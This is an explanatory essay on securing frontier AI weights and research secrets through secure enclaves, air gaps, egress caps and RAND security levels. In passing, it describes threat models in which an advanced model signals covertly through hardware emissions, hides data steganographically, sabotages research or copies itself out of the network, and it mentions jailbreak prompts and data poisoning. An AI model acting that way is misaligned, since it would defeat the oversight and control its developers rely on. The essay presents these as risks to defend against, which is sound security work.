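# Isolating only the most sensitive AI weights and research in secure enclaves

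## Model weights, research secrets and secure facilities

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, own trained models and know-how that rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to have. One proposal for protecting these assets is tiered isolation, in which a developer moves the most sensitive ones into an isolated enclave and keeps the rest of its research on ordinary networks. An enclave is a physically separate, access-controlled computing area with few and deliberately limited connections to the outside. The usual template is the SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), the kind of room where the US government keeps intelligence secrets.

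### What a thief could take

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust billions of them until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developers also save copies during training, called checkpoints. An unreleased checkpoint can be more capable than anything the developer sells, and it may lack safeguards. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the models companies use in-house, developers keep versions without built-in refusals, which they use for safety testing, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

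*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, explained that weights are an attractive target because building a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Building one takes chips, data and research, and the report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also takes knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout of its computations, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. These prices are old, but the argument depends on the gap between them.

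The developer also loses control of a stolen model. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do either with a copy running in someone else's data centre. Many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and redistribute the modified model, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda.

The other target is algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether in code, in a document or in somebody's head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights report, uses the term for better architectures and training methods, ways of improving a model after its main training, and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run or better at reasoning. The definition excludes weights,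 raw datasets and anything already public.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, with no research of their own, but they have only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen research insight instead helps the thief build later models, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A group without those could still sell the insight to somebody who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. A spy who obtained the method before its publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

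The value of a company's research secrets is hard to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. That figure covers the whole field, including published work, so it doesn't measure the value of any one company's secrets.

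Weights also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a developer cannot protect its insights without also securing its weights. It can, however, secure its weights without protecting its insights.

### Who might try, and what would stop them

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale used in most of this debate. After interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each to a security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures below are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

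| Attacker class | People, time and budget | What the attackers start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Their own hacking tools, no access | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but real access | SL3: likely stops them |
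| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level agencies | 100 specialists, including human spies, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

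The assurance is weaker towards the bottom of the table. For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would work. RAND also rated attackers' capabilities for single operations, and warned that the odds change when many operations are likely. To use invented numbers, if ten independent attempts each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. RAND says the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against the same target.

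RAND listed benchmark measures for each level. Up to SL3, they amount to demanding corporate security. The developer keeps weights on a few dedicated machines, and staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights, with a hardware-enforced egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time. The aim is to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected system, even when other defences fail. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely separate network, except for copies in production use, under protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

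All of this is compiled expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An SL4 or SL5 label therefore shows which measures a developer has taken, but it is much weaker evidence of which attacks would fail.

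Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since split the scale into weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). They write that a company might reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. This combination is close to tiered isolation, expressed in RAND's terms. By contrast, the restrictions at ISL4 and ISL5 affect researchers' daily work.

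### What makes a room a SCIF

Sensitive Compartmented Information is US intelligence material divided into compartments, each open only to the people listed for it. Officials may store and discuss it only in an accredited room or building that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705).

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier laboratories, has begun adapting those rules to AI. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires all protected weights and secrets to be kept in "Red Zones" built on the ICD 705 pattern. Any computer with a network path to the protected material must also be inside one. The draft's chapter *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* gives the construction details.

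Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous shell, with no gaps around ducts or cables and enough soundproofing that no one outside can listen in. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires one, and any such window must stay shut and be shielded against radio and optical leaks. People enter through a mantrap, a small vestibule that prevents anyone from following a colleague in. Only staff who have passed the highest of the draft's five grades of vetting may enter without an escort, and even they work under a two-person rule.

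Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Responders must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm if staff lock the secrets in approved containers before leaving, and within five minutes if they leave them out. Staff cannot lock running servers in such containers, so a server room would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power use varies with the work it is doing. A well-equipped spy can recover data from both. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for the defences against it. A Red Zone needs radio shielding, its own power conditioning, and wired connections for all its equipment. The draft bans wireless devices, including phones and smartwatches.

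The AI version differs most from the original SCIF in how rooms are accredited. A government official has to approve a defence contractor's room before it can be used as a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues give that job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager, and they replace government clearances with the company's own vetting. They list whether private vetting is good enough as an open question. Self-accreditation deserves at least as much doubt, because the person approving the room works for the company that wants to use it.

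A developer may also not need to meet every requirement. Thiergart and colleagues would let the choice of requirements depend on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research. Soundproofing, for example, does little to protect a weight file of several terabytes, which is too large to read aloud, but it does a good deal to protect a training technique that someone could explain in a sentence.

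Official guidance on physical security is still to come. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computing environment and leaves the building, its perimeter and its personnel to a separate initiative.

### Rooms, air gaps, diodes and chips

A SCIF and an air gap are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A SCIF is a physical standard, and the computers inside one may well exchange data with other SCIFs over encrypted government networks. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. An air-gapped network can still span several sites. The one that Thiergart and colleagues propose has no outside connection but can join sites through encrypted links. An air gap does not stop every attack, because people still carry drives and equipment across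 it. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 ways weights could be stolen.

Paying customers need to reach a model online, but a developer can keep a model behind an air gap and still use it internally as a coding and research agent. Thiergart and colleagues expect such internal deployment to become the main source of a model's value as AI takes over more AI research.

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. An inward diode can bring software updates into an isolated room without letting an intruder send anything back through it. An outward diode can send logs to a monitoring team without opening a path for commands to come in. A diode does not limit how much data passes in the permitted direction, so an intruder could use an outward diode with no egress limit to steal a weight file.

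The word "enclave" causes the most confusion, because engineers also use it for a secure region inside a chip. Confidential computing means running a computation in such a region, where the data stay encrypted or inaccessible to the rest of the machine. Unlike a locked room, it protects weights from a compromised server. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step but considered it too immature for production.

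Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips still depends on a secure region in the server's ordinary processor, and that commercial suppliers do not claim their products can withstand physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* likewise treats this kind of protection as insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings. For now, a developer worried about attacks by states therefore needs both the chips' security features and a physically secure room.

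### Where laboratories stand

Public estimates of laboratories' security are few and rough. In her May 2025 conference talk *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few had started on SL4, and that some were far behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because no company publishes its level.

That same month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to weights and a preliminary limit on outgoing bandwidth. In its accompanying report, Anthropic said the measures protect weights against non-state attackers. This aim roughly corresponds to SL3 in RAND's framework.

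A year later, the estimates had changed little. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, again without measurements to support this. The essay credits Anthropic with some steps towards SL4, including a rule that only approved programs may run, but notes that the company enforces its bandwidth limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The goal has changed more than the estimates, as Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The SL5 Task Force's undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at frontier organisations does not reach SL5.

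Anthropic's security lapses in spring 2026 fit an estimate of around SL3 or slightly below. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, earlier than planned. The company later exposed the source code of its Claude Code application by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside vendors also exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, beyond their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or broke into the core networks, so the episode reflects poorly on Anthropic's control of its suppliers but did not test the security of its weights.

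### Three designs

If SL3 is about right, developers are far from the security they would need to stop a determined state, and there are three broad views on how to reach it. Advocates of tiered isolation would put only a few weight copies, unreleased checkpoints or research secrets into an isolated enclave, like the "Weight Enclave" inside Thiergart and colleagues' larger network, and leave everything else on ordinary networks. Advocates of whole-network isolation would disconnect the entire research network from the outside. Others would keep the research network connected and rely on strict controls over who gets access, what code runs and how much data leaves.

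They differ on four questions. Can a developer separate its sensitive weights and research from the work that depends on them? How much could a thief smuggle out through the output that an enclave has to permit? How much will people carry out in their heads or reveal in conversation, regardless of physical security? And how much faster is research under tiering than when everything is isolated?

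## The case for isolating only the most sensitive assets

The case for tiered isolation starts from the claim that a small number of files account for most of the harm a thief could do straight away. The developer can keep those files in a few places, and most of its researchers can do their jobs without touching them. The developer can therefore impose very strict rules on a small area and let everyone else work much as before.

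The argument depends on every step being correct. If the files carry less of the danger than advocates suppose, a thief will take what lies outside the enclave. If most researchers need the files, the strict rules will apply to most of the staff, and the developer will bear much of the burden of whole-network isolation without getting its protection.

### From a few files to a small locked area

The claim about danger is strongest for weights because a thief can use them immediately. Weights are also easy to locate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as discrete digital artefacts, whereas research insights are scattered across hard drives, chat tools and people's heads.

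A developer can also choose to isolate only some of its models. Thiergart and colleagues reserve their strictest protection for "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass a capability threshold the developer sets. Lower-risk models stay outside, which keeps the list of files to isolate short.

All this concerns the short term. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that, over several years, some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model. They also see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, most of today's language models are based on the transformer, and participants in their workshop thought the idea behind its attention mechanism was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that developers may not be able to rely on protecting only a few of their most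 valuable assets.

Advocates of tiering can partly answer this by pointing out that many secrets don't last. Some innovations give a company an edge for only weeks before a rival finds the same trick or a better one, so putting them in an enclave makes little sense. Others stay valuable for years. Somebody has to tell the two apart in advance, and the researchers best placed to do so are also the people the enclave would inconvenience.

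The developer can largely decide how few places hold the files. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, and she expected companies to move them back into data centres. She also argued that SL5 would require radical simplification, because every addition to a system gives attackers more to exploit. A developer can more plausibly simplify one special-purpose area than a research network on which people install new software every day. The argument for isolation fits unreleased checkpoints and models for internal use better than models on public sale, which the developer may need to copy to several data centres to serve its customers.

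The evidence is weakest for the claim that most research doesn't require access to the weights. No laboratory appears to have published how many of its researchers need direct access to its best model, or how often. The claim is plausible for researchers who test new training methods on small models, clean data, or query a large model through an interface, because none of that work involves opening the weight file, but researchers who study the weights themselves do need access.

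If the claim holds, isolating only the most sensitive assets could greatly reduce the burden of security, because the rules for people near the weights are severe. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a developer interview its weight custodians and their referees, monitor their use of the protected systems intensively, screen them again every 13 months and restrict what they do after they leave. A company could put 30 people through that far more easily than 3,000. Thiergart has said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubted that many frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Both remarks count against imposing such conditions on everyone, and an advocate of tiering would say they also support imposing them on as few people as possible.

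### One level for weights, another for research

A developer can use RAND's paired scales to make this choice explicit, for example by combining WSL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights. ISL2 is close to good industry practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to add little to employees' daily work. Formal classification of documents, an insider-threat programme and a segmented network begin only at ISL3. The measures at ISL4 and ISL5 include isolated, shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

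ISL2 is meant to stop attackers no stronger than a lone professional, so a developer at WSL4 and ISL2 has accepted that a crime syndicate, let alone a foreign intelligence service, could probably steal its research. That may be reasonable for a company whose rivals will rediscover its techniques within months, but it looks much worse for one with a lead of several years.

RAND's researchers offer the combination in a single conditional sentence and decline to say which insights should be protected. That sentence is evidence that security specialists find the split coherent, but it is not a recommendation. WSL4 also falls short of a SCIF. A developer that wanted SCIF-like rooms for its weights would be aiming at WSL5 while its research stayed at ISL2, and RAND's researchers do not endorse a gap that wide in the published report.

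### Inside the Weight Enclave

The most detailed public design for such a room is the Weight Enclave in Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard. The standard also air-gaps the network around the enclave, so it is not purely tiered. The enclave protects the weights, and the air-gapped network protects the research and software that could help a rival build something comparable. A developer could put the same enclave beside an ordinary research network, but that would protect only the weights.

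A system belongs inside the secure enclave only if it needs direct access to a covered model's weights. Four kinds of work need that access: training; inference, which means running a model to get answers; fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model; and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

An enclave for training and running frontier models may contain most of a company's best chips and draw most of its electricity. It is small in the sense that few people enter it and few programs run there. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled whether the physical boundary should enclose a rack, a room or a whole building.

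The enclave runs only software that the developer has approved. Engineers test each program to a standard meant for state attackers, then sign it cryptographically so that a machine can detect any later change. The AI chips check the signature again before running anything, including the small routines within a larger job. The draft forbids interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types another. Even a change that would take a minute on an ordinary computer requires another round of testing and signing.

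Signatures do not prevent an intruder who controls the surrounding server from running several approved operations, each harmless on its own, in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current AI chips cannot prevent it. They suggest having the chip's built-in software check that operations follow an approved sequence, or combining many operations into one block and verifying the block as a whole. They list as an open question whether either approach is practical for training and interpretability work.

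Researchers get more freedom in the surrounding network, where they can write and run prototypes before the code has passed full human review. AI systems can do the same inside confined machines with few privileges. A covered model in the enclave might draft a plan for an experiment and send it to less capable models in the surrounding network, which would then run the experiment.

The enclave's physical rules are stricter than those for the surrounding rooms. Racks that process covered models need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, partly because an advanced model might learn to send signals by varying its hardware's emissions. Data passing between chips is encrypted. Cables that leave the secure zone run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when they carry encrypted traffic, whereas an ordinary SCIF needs such conduit only for unencrypted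 traffic. Operations on the weights require two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian. A developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

### What may leave and what may enter

Outgoing data passes through hardware that caps its rate of flow. The cap works even if nobody detects the attack, so it still slows a thief who has gone unnoticed for months. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap low enough that copying a model would take impractically long. They leave each developer to work out the rate from the size of its models and the attackers it fears.

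The cap works only while weight files are far larger than the results researchers need. The paper states this condition and says that a developer that can't meet it must find other controls. It suggests staying within the cap by putting data-intensive systems inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. The developer can also trim results before they leave, by averaging them or deleting the long intermediate reasoning that many models write before an answer. Monitoring, including checks for steganography (hiding data inside innocent-looking files), supplements these measures.

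Each enclave must fit within a single facility. A developer may build several but may not link them directly by network. Anything too large for the cap has to travel between them on encrypted drives, which makes training across several sites hard. The drives are exempt from the cap, and one could carry an entire model out of the facility, so protection during a transfer depends on the encryption and on the two people who authorised the transfer.

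Incoming data poses a different problem because a file from outside can contain an attack on the model itself. Someone might plant training examples that teach a model hidden behaviour, or write a prompt that gets it to bypass its safeguards (a jailbreak). Thiergart and colleagues would therefore first send all external data to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. There, automated detectors check text, code, images and audio, and quarantine anything suspicious. Human reviewers decide what happens to the quarantined data, although they may review only a sample if there is too much. The developer also records which detector version checked which data, so it can recheck the data when detectors improve.

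In the draft, this staging area protects the whole isolated network. A developer with only an enclave would have to put the staging area at the enclave's boundary, and more traffic would probably pass through it because every internal tool and dataset would count as external.

The limit on outgoing data offers much stronger assurance than the screening of incoming data. The limit is physical, while the screening depends on detectors that the paper itself acknowledges are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If the screening fails, the limit still helps, because an attacker who corrupts a model from outside has no faster way to get the weights out. But the limit does nothing to stop sabotage, and a corrupted model could ruin months of research without sending out any data.

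### The route of one checkpoint

Under the draft's rules, a developer trains any model it expects to pass its threshold inside the enclave, so the finished checkpoint never has to be moved in. The training data comes in through staging, the training code carries valid signatures, and the earlier checkpoints stay inside too. If the developer instead trained on an ordinary cluster and moved only the final file into a vault, a thief might already have a checkpoint from a few days before the end of training, which is likely to be nearly as good.

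If the model has to go to a second enclave, two authorised people release it onto an encrypted drive and staff carry it there. The second enclave then runs it under the same rules.

Next, the team writes an evaluation outside the enclave and removes the obvious bugs by trying it on a weaker model. Engineers test and sign the code, then run it inside the enclave. If there are 10,000 questions and each answer takes up ten kilobytes, the full transcripts total about 100 megabytes. The team first receives just a pass or fail mark for each question, which takes up less than two kilobytes in total. If the marks look odd, the team can request individual transcripts. The code for any new kind of question needs another signature.

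A university researcher might want to test whether a cleverly worded request can get the model to help with something dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues describe no route for a query from outside the company, so this example extrapolates from their other rules. Detectors in the staging area would flag her prompt, because the draft treats jailbreak attempts as malicious code, and a human reviewer would have to clear it by hand. Approved software would then run the prompt, and the answer would leave the enclave through the capped channel. If the network outside the enclave were an ordinary one, a member of staff could email her the answer that afternoon. In the draft's architecture, that network is also air-gapped, so someone would have to arrange a second transfer to get the answer out.

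In an opinion piece on security practices for AI laboratories, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that questioning a model from outside is too shallow for a good audit, and that interpretability work is almost impossible without access to the model's internals. They propose letting auditors work with the weights inside a SCIF that serves as a secure reading room. Auditors would hand over their phones and work as they like inside, but could not take paper or drives in or out.

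An outside auditor would find it harder to work in a Weight Enclave. Without custodian clearance, she could move through the surrounding secure zone only if a custodian accompanied her and logged what she did. The ban on interactive coding would also force her to submit each script for testing and signing. This is a poor fit for exploratory interpretability, which tends to proceed by trying something, looking at the result, and trying something else. A developer that wanted serious outside audits would have to relax that rule in part of the enclave and accept unreviewed code next to its most valuable file.

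### A sealed data centre for finished models

A narrower version of the idea leaves out research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes. It relies on formal methods to prove mathematically that critical components, including the protocols between parts, meet their specifications. Engineers include only the features the job needs, and the software stays fixed.

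RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its researchers accept that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule them out for most other purposes. They also say that developers could build one now with proven technology, although RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach. The narrower task probably explains much of the difference, because isolating a building that runs a finished model is far easier than isolating a company that is still developing the next one. The proposal is still a design, and the researchers call for detailed engineering and a prototype, so there is not yet evidence that such a building would withstand a top-priority state operation.

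*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 slide deck by Comer and Young, shows the kind of trade-offs involved in protecting an AI data centre from a state attacker. Comer works at RAND, and the deck looks like part of the same effort, though it doesn't mention the report. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, mapped the steps the data centre performs, and cut every step and feature they could. This left a custom system with no networking and fixed software. Few people work on site, staff restrict what is physically brought in, and users have to put up with delays and intermittent service.

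Comer and Young favour small sealed systems and see "limited upside" in adding controls to general-purpose computers. The slides give no data for this view, which is the judgement of two engineers after one design exercise. It bears directly on the proposal to keep the research network connected.

Fixed software is the main obstacle to using such a facility for a developer's own research. Nobody can train or fine-tune a model where the programs never change, and an interpretability researcher could not try out a new tool. The facility would suit a government customer, or an internal model used mostly to answer questions. Other work with sensitive weights would still need something like the Weight Enclave.

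### Who argues for tiering

Outright advocates of this approach are hard to find. Volkov and colleagues come closest, pairing SCIFs for people who audit weights with hardened laptops for other frontier research. These laptops have no USB port or printer and do little except log the user in and connect to the company's systems. Researchers could still remember what they read on the screen, but copying large files would be slow and error-prone.

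Two leaks prompted the proposal. Meta was gradually releasing its LLaMA model to researchers and partners when a copy appeared on the message board 4chan, a week after the announcement. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral also leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Both developers had handed out the complete file. The leaks are good evidence for keeping weights in few places, but weaker evidence for SCIFs in particular. As the proposal acknowledges, neither case was specifically about access for auditors, and Mistral had shared its model with business partners who wanted to build products.

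Volkov and colleagues believe SCIFs could easily be worth their cost if developers put them in universities and cities with many AI companies, and they suggest borrowing existing ones. They give no figures to support this. They leave to later research whether working in a SCIF would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, by half or by a factor of ten. That range is too wide to tell whether reading rooms would be worthwhile.

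OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in August the company could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack capability in OpenAI's risk framework. While developing Astra, OpenAI had begun applying stricter security to its more capable models and the work around them. The measures included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of weights. OpenAI paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet the stricter standards.

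This is tiering by model, since the rules tighten as capability rises and other work continues under the old ones. The measures stop well short of a SCIF, as Help Net Security mentions no separate building or air gap. OpenAI also did not present them as a reason to leave its research secrets on ordinary networks. The pause shows that when a project can't yet comply with a tiered rule, work on the most sensitive model stops, and that may be the work a frontier developer least wants to delay.

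## The case for isolating the whole research network

OpenAI's stricter rules for Astra covered one model and the work around it. Advocates of whole-network isolation would isolate everything a developer's researchers use. They argue that the secrets a rival needs to build the next model are spread across code, chat messages, documents and people, and that a secure enclave for the weights protects none of these.

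Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A spy could copy the code, steal the document or get one of the developers talking. RAND's scale bars weights from laptops at WSL2, which rules out many kinds of attack. The same rule would not work for research, because researchers write their code and notes on those laptops. An egress limit would also help little, since a cap tight enough to hold back terabytes of weights still lets a few pages of text through.

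### The ordinary network as a way in

An ordinary network beside an enclave also gives an attacker somewhere to start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that flaws in version-control software may let an attacker run code on a machine as soon as someone copies a repository. An intruder could therefore hide malicious code in an open-source project that a researcher copies. The intruder could then read the researcher's files, collect passwords and move on to other machines, one of which may hold code due to be moved into the enclave.

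This argument is stronger for research secrets and sabotage than for weights. The intruder in the example already has the research. To steal the weights, they would still have to get harmful code through the enclave's testing and signing, and the cap on outgoing data would then slow the theft. Sabotaging a training run might be easier.

An air gap around the research network would leave an intruder's malicious code with no connection for receiving instructions or sending files out. To steal data, the intruder would need a person to carry it out or a radio leak that the shielding had missed. Malicious code could still get in through the outside software and data that researchers would continue to import.

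### The outer network in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues offer the most complete public design for an isolated research network. Their air-gapped network surrounds the Weight Enclaves and is used for model development, training and internal deployment. It can include offices in cities such as San Francisco, so researchers would not have to live near the data centres. Every office would have to meet the same physical security rules as the data centres.

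Under those rules, all computers on the network must stay in Red Zones, so a researcher could not open her code at home. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones. Two teams in different cities could share files over the network, but they would have to leave their Red Zones to hold a video call, and they could not discuss protected work during it.

The vetting rules are harder still to apply to a whole research staff. Read literally, the escort rule for Red Zones requires every researcher on the outer network either to have the same clearance as the people who guard the weights or to be escorted all day by a cleared colleague. The draft defines four lower grades, so presumably not everyone is meant to have the highest, but it does not explain how people with lower grades would get much work done.

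In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on weights, said that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested" for SL5. He explained that most work in the laboratories would not need direct access to the full frontier model's weights. Nevo was describing protection for weights, but the draft that Thiergart and colleagues published a year later also protects research. Under that draft, anyone whose computer can reach that research also needs a room built like a SCIF.

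Traffic between sites has to cross ground the developer doesn't control. At each connection, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one maker's firmware or key handling still has to get past the other maker's device. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this the "Rule of Two". Each device must pass level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies some devices to a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

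Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several encryptors in series could secure a long-distance link against a state. That doubt helps explain why they ban direct links between Weight Enclaves, but they still let a company's research travel over encrypted links between the offices and data centres of the outer network. This may be a reasonable compromise, since researchers in different cities could hardly collaborate by courier, but it leaves the research less well protected than the weights.

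### A laboratory that mostly works for itself

The outer network makes most sense for the kind of laboratory Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, one that is close to fully automating AI research and uses its best models mainly for its own work. Those models could speed up the development of their successors, which would give foreign states a strong reason to steal them or stop the work. The draft therefore assumes an attacker in RAND's top class, OC5.

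Such an attacker might want more than weights and research. The draft also covers a model's inputs, which an attacker could corrupt, and its outputs, which a rival could use to train its own model. The aim is to keep all of this secret, unaltered and available for use. A model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network also counts as an insider threat. The draft has no measures specifically for that case, but it says many of the defences against states are likely to help.

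Whole-network isolation is less suited to a developer that depends on selling its best model, because the copies it runs for customers would have to sit outside the air gap. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. For such a developer, isolation protects research and unreleased models much better than it protects released ones.

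The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Their inclusion therefore isn't evidence that either company plans to disconnect its researchers.

### What ISL4 and ISL5 require

RAND describes another version of isolation in its two highest levels for research secrets, ISL4 and ISL5. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at ISL5 would also follow the ISL4 rules. The table draws on benchmarks from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

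| Area | ISL4 | ISL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | An air gap around production systems that use highly sensitive insights; no Wi-Fi | Complete network isolation for the most protected insights |
| Conversation | Soundproof rooms for extremely sensitive discussions | No discussion outside approved secure areas, even in private |
| Remote work | Only from a few approved offices | None |
| Travel | Prior approval, especially for high-risk destinations | Security review and senior approval for high-risk trips; outright bans for some roles or destinations |
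| Staff | Disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to coercion | Government clearance or an equivalent; possibly living quarters on or beside the site |
| Compartments | Separate encryption keys; few or no shared databases | No staff shared between the top compartments; separate suppliers |
| Software | No AI coding assistants hosted by outside companies | Mathematically verified system software for high-sensitivity algorithms |

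Many of the ISL4 rules are meant to catch insiders. People in sensitive jobs must take holidays, so that whoever covers for them might notice something wrong. Security staff circulate slightly different versions of a secret recipe, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person or team that leaked it. The operating system marks every copy made from a sensitive file and blocks saving copies to unapproved locations. Staff may have to open their bags on the way out.

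The coding-assistant rule would be less of a burden for a frontier developer than for most companies, since it can run its own models inside the isolated network. But an assistant with access to most of a company's code might reveal one compartment's secrets to an employee cleared only for another, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also raise.

The ISL5 benchmark would restrict who can do the research, because it limits access to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons, and rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals. According to AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China by some measures. That figure is based on where people took their first degrees, and some of them will since have become US citizens, so it doesn't show how many would fail a clearance. Still, it suggests that a laboratory adopting the rule could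 lose people who would be very hard to replace.

The arguments for isolating the whole research network are compatible with dividing it into compartments, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make their main defence. If 2,000 researchers share one air-gapped network and can all read the same code, a foreign agency needs to recruit only one of them to steal it. Compartments limit what that person can take. Yet AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and the researchers at RAND admit that a ban on working in more than one top compartment would be particularly hard to apply. A developer that wants protection against both hackers and spies would have to accept the burdens of both an air gap and compartments.

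The RAND researchers developed these benchmarks with help from 20 experts, only one of whom listed AI research as an area of expertise. Participants with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought the advanced physical measures were essential against states, while some with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence of what security specialists think a spy could exploit than of what restrictions a research team could work under.

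### National projects

Governments have isolated research on this scale before. Staff at Los Alamos, the secret town where the US developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War, lived on site and could not communicate freely with the outside world. They could discuss their work only with close colleagues and had to report contact with people outside their usual circles. AI Frontiers uses the comparison to examine what a "Manhattan Project for AI" would require, and finds that the biggest difference may be the labour market, because private companies now compete for the same engineers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University, predicted that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

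Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early call for a nationally protected AI project in a 2024 essay. The following year Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, examined whether existing facilities could support one. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone's report takes no position on whether to start such a project but argues that today's data centres could doom it from the beginning.

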